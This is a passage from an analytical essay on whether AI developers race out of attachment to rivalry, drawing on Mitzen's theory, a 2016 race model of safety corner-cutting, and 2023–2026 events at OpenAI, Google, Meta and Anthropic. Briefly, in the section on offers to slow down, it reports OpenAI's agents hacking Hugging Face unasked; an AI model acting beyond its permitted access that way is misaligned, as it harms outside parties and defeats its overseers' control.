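In Mitzen's account, states learn to predict each other's behaviour over many rounds of interaction, and release cycles play the equivalent role for AI developers. A company releases a model, compares it with competing models on public benchmarks, and expects its rivals to respond within weeks. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. A company that can count on such responses can plan its hiring and training runs around them, even if it does not know how careful its rivals are.

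In Mitzen's account, long-standing rivals end up "motivated to compete, whatever the object". AI developers do compete over things that few customers want. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result first. When Google DeepMind followed two days later, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited out of respect for the organisers' wishes. OpenAI's researchers insisted that they had waited as long as anyone had asked them to. Pride isn't the only reason to argue over the timing, since a gold medal also impresses recruits and investors.

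A company can be careful without rivals, but to be the leading lab it needs rivals who try to beat it and fail. In February 2023 OpenAI's partner Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

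If Mitzen is right, a general slowdown would threaten these companies' sense of who they are as well as their income, because they get that sense from competing. She adds that actors may not know they depend on a rivalry, because the dependence comes from habit rather than conscious thought. Asking executives whether they enjoy the race would therefore reveal little about whether their companies depend on it.

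### A race without self-image

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed that companies could cut corners on safety even if they didn't care about their self-image. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

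Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it overtakes whenever es exceeds Δ. To stay ahead, the leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/e, which makes the chance of disaster 1 − Δ/e, or zero once the lead reaches e.

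| Lead (Δ) | Disaster if e = 0.25 | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two evenly matched teams drop every precaution, even if they dislike each other only slightly. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the width of the range in which capabilities fall, n is the number of teams, and e is how much they dislike one another. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risk when they know more about one another, which suggests that a public leaderboard may be a hazard.

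The assumptions are harsh, since one team wins everything at a single moment and all safety work slows a team down. Real developers release many models and lose customers when a product misbehaves, which discourages some carelessness. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman applied similar reasoning to countries in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a race is also likely to end in war or loss of control, so each country should prefer to hold back as long as it can check that the other is doing the same. By 2026 developers had another reason to hurry, because AI had begun to speed up AI research. If a small lead can grow by itself, developers benefit from cutting corners early to get one.

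Other critics think that talk of a race is partly an excuse. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies invoke an arms race with China to set their own limits on acceptable risk, which in a democracy is a job for the public and its representatives. The paper contrasts this with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and who proposed, during the nuclear arms race, that atomic power should expose people to a risk of at most about 100 deaths a year per million. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, as reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Spread over ten years, that is about 10,000 deaths a year per million, or a hundred times Starr's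 limit. Hubinger's figure is a personal guess, and Starr was writing about power stations, not the weapons programmes that were racing. But Starr's example shows that people can agree on a limit during a race.

The 2016 model can represent self-image without changing form, because a team that hates to come second has a higher e. So when a company takes fewer precautions under pressure, we can't tell whether it is protecting its self-image or its income. Its response to an enforceable agreement that both teams take full precautions would distinguish the two. Under the agreement, the leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from Δ/e to 1. The follower's would rise from (1 − e)Δ/e to 1 − e, unless it considers losing as bad as a disaster, in which case its payoff would stay the same. A team that just wants to win should therefore sign. A team attached to the racing itself might refuse,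 much as the company with the leader's self-image in the decision model released its product at a material loss.

A company's refusal would count as evidence only if the company could check that others were complying and had no good reason to expect to overtake them later.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried about a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

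Few promises about rivals would be harder for a company to keep. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects share its values and how close they are, and it has never publicly named a rival that qualifies. It came nearest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic. The talks quickly failed, and Altman was back within days. Most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave if he wasn't reinstated, so we can't infer much from this about how the company would treat the promise in calmer times.

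OpenAI's later documents are about staying in the race. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are fairly strict, and outsiders should be able to see if OpenAI uses the clause. Still, the 2016 model predicts such a clause, because in that model a team whose rival lowers its safety does best by lowering its own.

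Version 2 of OpenAI's safety policy was still current when METR published its comparison of the industry's policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in December 2025. That version requires OpenAI to have safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capabilities, and even during development if the capabilities are "Critical". Eight of the twelve companies METR covered had conditions for halting development. xAI was one of the four that did not, and had conditions only for halting release.

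Reports of hurried testing are more direct evidence. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. A spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners but conceded the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competition. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. This may well be true, since software can run thousands of checks overnight, but some dangers take people time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that certain dangerous abilities were discovered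 only two months into testing.

According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reporting does not show why the executives were in a hurry. A company that wanted to be the leading lab might behave this way, but so would one that was afraid of losing customers.

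### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google offers a better comparison because it lost its lead twice, under different circumstances. It first lost the lead in June 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3, then the most impressive language model in the world. GPT-3 was built on the transformer, a design that Google's own researchers had invented. Google still kept its best chatbots away from the general public for more than two years, which would be surprising if a wounded self-image makes a company reckless.

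OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red". In January 2023 the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI, and to speed up its reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March.

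Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, had changed a risk assessment in which her staff advised against launching. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks, and that senior leaders had then approved a limited, experimental launch.

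GPT-3 had not threatened Google's search engine, which brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, but ChatGPT looked like a possible replacement for it. Google hurried only when it might lose its main income, having stayed calm when it lost only prestige, which favours the profit explanation. A defender of the theory could answer that only specialists noticed GPT-3, whereas the general public also noticed ChatGPT, and Mitzen holds that a self-image needs other people's recognition. But the specialists who noticed GPT-3 included Google's own engineers and the people it hoped to hire.

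Google kept moving fast after it recovered. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, a short report on testing and risks, about three weeks later. Google and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about how they handle severe risks, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking that promise. Google said it had tested the model and that the first release was experimental. Google was near the front again when it released the model, and a company in a close race has as much reason to hurry when it is slightly ahead as when it is slightly behind.

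### Meta gives up openness

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that letting anyone download Meta's models was good for developers, for Meta and for the world, and safer than the alternatives. Openness was the closest thing Meta's AI work had to a defining principle.

Meta then fell behind. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high ranking on a popular leaderboard, but the ranking belonged to a version tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. The organisers said Meta had misread their rules. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions. That June it agreed to pay more than $14 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new superintelligence group. On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what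 we choose to open source". A spokesperson said the company's position hadn't changed and that it would keep training both open and closed models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the new group's first model, without its weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

Zuckerberg had already reserved the right to keep a dangerous model closed. But he acted on it after a disappointing launch, when Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI and had more reason to sell access. Meta's self-image as an open developer didn't prevent the change. Nobody seems to have written beforehand that Meta cared more about being a leader than about being open, though one could say so now.

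Competitive pressure may also have reduced risk in one respect, by leading Meta to retreat from open weights. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. A closed model is easier to monitor and withdraw, though independent researchers can't examine it as closely.

### Offers to slow down

By September 2026 the danger was much easier to see. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without anyone asking them to. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had thought that slowing down made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, but he now believed that an extra year or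 two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step immediately. Nolan notes that the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

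Altman had already told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, possibly together with others, though he wasn't sure that all of them would agree. He told Fortune that the industry "cannot let egos or incentives for profit" get in the way (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He listed egos separately from profit, which fits the theory. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He conceded that the shift towards safety would have a cost (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). He also promised that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but added that pacing was not stopping (Constantin, 2026).

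On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for four layers of checks on the companies' work, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the companies police themselves. Basu points out that OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent on the same day.

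Two months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and asked developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman had also described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would struggle to control the pace of the technology at all, and would find it even harder to get every developer to agree on how to do so.

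#### Does this count against attachment to the race?

Wanting to be the leading lab pushes developers to take more risk to some extent. Mitzen expects rivals who are rigidly attached to their conflict to neither look for a way out nor debate what the other side is really like. But in 2026 executives were publicly looking for a way out, and more than a thousand employees had asked the US government to support the tools this would require. New evidence of danger also made these companies reconsider, whereas rigid actors are supposed to cling to their habits after bad news.

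But most of this support required little sacrifice. In the 2016 model, a promise that nobody enforces changes nothing, because each team still gains by undercutting the other. A company determined to keep racing could therefore sign the accord as readily as one that wanted to stop. Signing even had advantages, since politicians were discussing urgent regulation and the accord left the companies in charge. A joint slowdown could also save each company a lot of money on computing power without losing it customers, which is one reason competition law forbids many such agreements. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's support for legal reasons. This obstacle is real, but it also gives an excuse to anybody who would rather talk about slowing down than do it.

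Elon Musk's record is a reason not to take such statements at face value. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI, and later that month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Some of the commitments did have drawbacks for the companies that made them. Evaluators who can publish freely may embarrass the company that admits them, and Anthropic went on to delay its next model. Altman may have replied quickly on evaluators because he was persuaded, or because he was unwilling to let a rival look more responsible. If developers are competitors in Mitzen's sense, ready to compete over anything, they can also compete over safety, and their attachment to the rivalry would then make the public somewhat safer.

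Pacing also leaves the rivalry in place. Both Amodei and Altman stress that they don't mean a halt, so new models and rankings would still appear, but less often. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly froze the number of their missile launchers but kept fitting more warheads to each missile. An actor that needs its rival can accept an agreement like that. Mitzen thinks repeated public meetings, at which each side has to justify its conduct, can slowly loosen the attachment to the rivalry, but a single ceremony at the White House is hardly enough.

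The kind of limit a company supports may be better evidence of how much it values being the leader than whether it supports a limit at all. A speed limit that applies equally to every company tends to preserve their ranking, so a leader attached to its rank should favor one. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do it "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A ceiling on capability lets the companies behind catch up while the leader waits for safeguards. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is closer to a ceiling, which is more surprising from a company that has always wanted to be at the cutting edge, though OpenAI has given up nothing so far by proposing it.

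Mowshowitz argues that a developer can pull others towards better practices from second or joint first place, and that racing for the lead mainly makes everyone else race too. If he is right, a company that says it needs to lead for the sake of safety should be willing to let a rival pass it rather than cut its precautions. Developers that are behind, such as Meta and xAI, have the most to gain from a ceiling that others can verify. If one of them refused it and could give no commercial reason, that would be the first good evidence that a developer valued the race for its own sake.

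## Where does the comparison between states and companies fail?

The comparison is weakest when it comes to membership. Most citizens belong to a state from birth and suffer when it does badly, but people who work for an AI developer chose the company, can leave it, and can take its self-image with them to another. This weakens the main argument for saying that a group can have a need that individuals have. In a few respects, though, a company is more like a single person than a state is, because a handful of founders wrote down its purpose, hired people who shared it, and kept control.

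### Why treat a state as a person at all?

Mitzen accepts that states are not human beings, but gives three reasons for treating them as if they needed ontological security. One is that her opponents already treat states as persons when they assume that states want physical security, though it is hard to say what a state's body is. No particular piece of territory is vital as a heart is, and if the body is the population, somebody has to decide how many deaths would amount to the death of the state. East Germany ceased to exist without losing a single citizen, because it lost its sovereignty, which isn't physical.

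In *States and Ontological Security*, Zarakol argues that even a human being needs a sense of self to know which parts of the body to protect, since people with a rare disorder feel that a healthy limb doesn't belong to them and want surgeons to remove it. On this view, anyone who says that a state cares about its survival has already assumed that it has a self. This argument works against critics who accept that states care about survival but deny that they have selves, but a critic could also reject both assumptions.

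Mitzen's next reason is that people need a stable society around them, so they grow attached to their group and to what sets it apart from others. Groups stay distinct partly by keeping their dealings with other groups regular. If the state lost its distinctiveness, its citizens would feel less secure, so the state behaves as if it had the need itself.

In *Critical Situations, Fundamental Questions and Ontological Insecurity in World Politics* (2018), Ejdus notes Paul Roe's objection that a state may give its citizens ontological security without needing any itself. One possible reply, based on Zarakol's argument, is that an institution can reassure people about life's largest questions only if it seems sure of its own answers, and that a modern state claiming such authority has to seek stable relations with other states to maintain it.

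Finally, Mitzen argues that the assumption explains patterns that outlast individual leaders. Besides the four American statesmen who distrusted Moscow in much the same way, she cites international law, which most states follow most of the time, whatever their form of government or leader. But mutual advantage would also produce much of this compliance, since a state that breaks a fishing treaty can expect its neighbours to break it too.

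### Krolikowski's and Lebow's objections

Scholars often justify treating the state as a person by saying that this generates hypotheses which the evidence supports. Krolikowski (2008), in *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism*, traces this defence to the economist Milton Friedman, who held that a theory's assumptions can be unrealistic if its predictions are good. This defence depends on the predictions, and Krolikowski argues that China doesn't behave as Mitzen's theory would predict. She finds ontological insecurity only among individual Chinese people, according to Sverdrup-Thygeson (2025), in *Ontological Security with Chinese Characteristics?*. She also thinks that assuming state and citizens share a single self makes it hard to study how the state, a changing institution, can make its citizens more secure or less.

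Sverdrup-Thygeson replies that a large country needs some shared sense of self to hold together, and that it can have one without being uniform. This seems right about what a shared identity does for a country, but it doesn't show that anything other than the country's people feels threatened when that identity is in doubt.

Lebow (2016) goes further and concludes that neither states nor people have identities. Leaders, citizens and foreigners try to give a nation labels that suit their own projects, and different labels become prominent in different settings. Leaders often invoke these labels to justify policies they chose for other reasons. Belgian speeches about honour and British speeches about liberty may have done the same.

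Steele answered Lebow in *State Consciousness and Ontological Security* (2022), a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. He wrote that the objections weren't new and that Lebow had not engaged directly with the replies Steele and Mitzen gave in the mid-2000s. He would rather move on than settle the matter, because the concept of ontological security helps scholars study how groups at different levels struggle over identity, even if the state as a person is only a metaphor. That is a fair defence of a field of research, but a metaphor isn't enough for a prediction, which has to specify which people will behave in the predicted way and why.

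### Friedman's argument was about companies

A company is easier to treat as a person than a state is. The law lets a company own property, sue and go bankrupt, and economists routinely describe it as a single actor that wants profit. Friedman's best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions, published in 1953, was about companies. He argued that managers may not make the calculations that textbooks describe, but that a company that strays far from profitable behaviour is unlikely to stay in business.

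Mitzen's assumption is harder to apply to companies because competition tends to remove those that give up profit to protect a self-image, unless the self-image also helps them earn more. States rarely disappear, so they can keep a damaging attachment for decades. A developer with Anthropic's cash reserves could do so for a while, but its rivals would gain on it in the meantime.

A company's body is also no easier to identify than a state's. East Germany disappeared even though its people stayed where they were. Inflection AI, a start-up that made a chatbot, continued to exist after Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

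### Employees who can leave

Mitzen's argument from members depends on how much those members need the group. Nationality shapes people's language, schooling and legal rights, and few can change it quickly. Employees who changed jobs would keep their profession, their friends and often a cause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and that many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They had formed their self-image before they joined, and the company gave them a way to act on it.

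Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how an employee's identity can diverge from the company's. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. He said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but thought that pressure to race would lead people to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Coxon left the group to keep to his own view of what a responsible researcher does, whereas Mitzen would expect members to defend the group that gives them their identity.

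Coxon had little time to become attached to Anthropic, and he was one person in a company of more than 5,000. The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, is more revealing. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. They agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left, so an employee's decision to stay doesn't show that the company has calmed their fears. Hubinger's answer also fits poorly with Zarakol's account of how institutions reassure people, since few people would be comforted by an institution whose senior staff admit that they don't know what to do. Working on the problem may still comfort employees in a different way, by giving them a purpose.

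OpenAI lost far more of its safety staff. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team for controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, later estimated that about half of the staff working on the long-term risks of powerful AI had gone. He had refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI dropped that condition once it became public.

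When the most worried people leave one company for another, the staff at each company come to agree more. Anthropic could therefore acquire a strong shared self-image through hiring alone, without anyone feeling the dread that Laing and Giddens describe. Leaders also have a commercial reason to act in character, because staff may leave if they don't. This weakens the company-survival reading, because a company that risks a large contract to keep its researchers is still protecting its business. The researchers' self-image could explain the decision even if the company has none of its own.

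The routine reading becomes slightly stronger, because if people who doubt a safety procedure tend to resign, those who remain will find it easier to carry on with it. Few frontier developers are now more careful than Anthropic, so some of its safety researchers may also stay despite their doubts.

### A self-image can outlive the company

Seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that they did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. The founders kept their self-image by starting another company, but Belgians who disliked their government's response to Germany could not start another country.

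After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They were prepared to leave the company almost empty in order to stay together. Loyalty to Altman and to one another explains this well, and so does money, because the crisis had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. Attachment to OpenAI as an institution is a poor explanation, since the directors they were defying were legally responsible for its mission.

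Companies also change owners and names. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with another of its AI teams in 2023, Facebook became Meta in 2021, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. A company can survive without keeping its self-image, because a buyer can keep it running and discard its founders' idea of what it was for.

Ejdus argues that a group becomes ontologically insecure when a crisis forces it to discuss questions it normally leaves alone, such as whether it will come to an end. Nations seldom dwell on this question because most of them imagine an eternal future, although some small ones live in permanent fear of extinction. People who join a start-up know from the beginning that it may fail, and its investors usually spread their money over several companies because they expect some to collapse. Founders often stake a whole company on one product. A company that risks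 bankruptcy may therefore just be taking a business gamble, whereas a government that risks its country's existence is doing something extraordinary that needs a special explanation. This is the most serious weakness of the company-survival reading, which can only be supported by cases where a company takes a risk that the potential commercial gain doesn't justify.

### Courts, investors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

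The rival states Mitzen describes have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Developers do have governments above them, and OpenAI's restructuring shows how those governments can constrain them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 added a business whose investors could earn only limited profits. In December 2024 it announced a plan for the non-profit to give up control of the business. It withdrew the plan the following May, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The final arrangement of October 2025 removed the limit on profits but let the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoint the directors of the business. Delaware's attorney general also secured a commitment that the directors would consider only the mission,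 not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety.

Two state officials thus helped decide what OpenAI would be. Outsiders have occasionally done the same to countries. American officials drafted most of the constitution in which Japan renounced war, and many Japanese people came to see pacifism as part of their national character. But this happened after Japan had lost a war, whereas regulators can impose terms on a company at any time.

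This difference mainly weakens the public-safety reading, because a government could forbid a dangerous release however the company sees itself. The difference has little effect so far, because the limits on speed that developers discussed in 2026 are voluntary.

Investors are another constraint that states don't have, though Anthropic's founders have limited investors' power. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a single share held jointly by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. Founders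 also have more power than investors at most other developers.

| Developer | Who controls the board |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust picks four of seven directors, and the founders effectively pick the other three |
| OpenAI | The non-profit foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes in Google's parent company |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes |
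| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |

The trust is a weaker safeguard for Anthropic's self-image than its four seats suggest. It can be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore unite against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. But one founder who sides with the trust can save it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, notes that the trustees have no say in daily decisions, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not one built for AI safety.

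The law also gives the directors more freedom than duty. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its board balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the board balances these interests. Someone injured by a model might sue for the injury, but couldn't ask a court to hold Anthropic to its purpose.

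The November 2026 listing put more pressure on Anthropic through its employees' wealth than through shareholders' votes. NPR reports that the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, about $44 million each on average. If the estimate includes the founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Amodei said that day that Anthropic would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He may well mean it, and the founders have the votes to resist outside investors. But a delay that halved the share price would now cost the average employee millions of dollars, and employees could help overrule the trust.

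The listing makes it harder to test whether Anthropic gives up safety to protect its self-image. If the company rushes a release in 2027, someone could say it was defending its image as a leading developer, but its staff and founders would also have had billions of dollars at stake.

### Young routines, and whose self-image it is

The Cold War had lasted for decades by the time Mitzen's two rivals were supposedly attached to it. Anthropic's oldest formal safety routine, the RSP, is only three years old, and few employees were there when it began. The company grew from seven people to 5,300 in under six years, or about tenfold every two years. If that growth was steady, about nine in ten employees joined in the last two years.

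Rapid hiring weakens the routine reading, because most staff have had little time to become attached to a company's routines. But it may also help a routine survive, because newcomers who inherit a test without hearing the arguments behind it are less likely to notice when it stops working. Five people who had worked at Anthropic or knew it well told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If so, the company's self-image could fade as newcomers outnumber the people who held it, without anyone making a decision that contradicts it.

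Some of Anthropic's early members still control it, so "Anthropic's self-image" may mean nothing more than Dario Amodei's. Mitzen's argument about patterns that outlast leaders can't settle this, because Anthropic has had only one chief executive. Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days, and Zuckerberg has always led Meta. Google is the partial exception, since its founders no longer manage it. Sundar Pichai was in charge both when Google made its promise about weapons and when it dropped it, so a change of leader can't explain the reversal, and a lasting company self-image can't either.

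If one founder's psychology explains what a company does, none of the three readings describes the company as a group, though their predictions may hold for as long as the founder stays. This problem affects Steele's version of the theory least, because he already studies the leaders who act and speak for a state.

The same concentration of power makes a company a better subject for the theory in some ways. If any collective acts like one person with one story about itself, a young company run by its founders probably does. An analyst has to piece together what Britain thought it stood for in 1862 from quarrelling politicians, but OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation state a purpose in a sentence or two. A company can also ask job applicants about their beliefs, while states can't usually choose their citizens for theirs. A prime minister can lose a vote, but at Anthropic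 nobody outside the founders' circle can outvote it on most matters.

Lebow's objection still applies, because leaders can use a written purpose to justify what they want to do anyway. It is also unclear whether a purpose imposed from the top will last. Zarakol describes how the pharaoh Akhenaten replaced Egypt's many cults with the worship of one god in the fourteenth century BCE and built a new capital for that god in about five years. Egyptians abandoned both the religion and the city soon after his death. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the company's founders have left. No one will know until then whether the company will keep behaving as it did under them.
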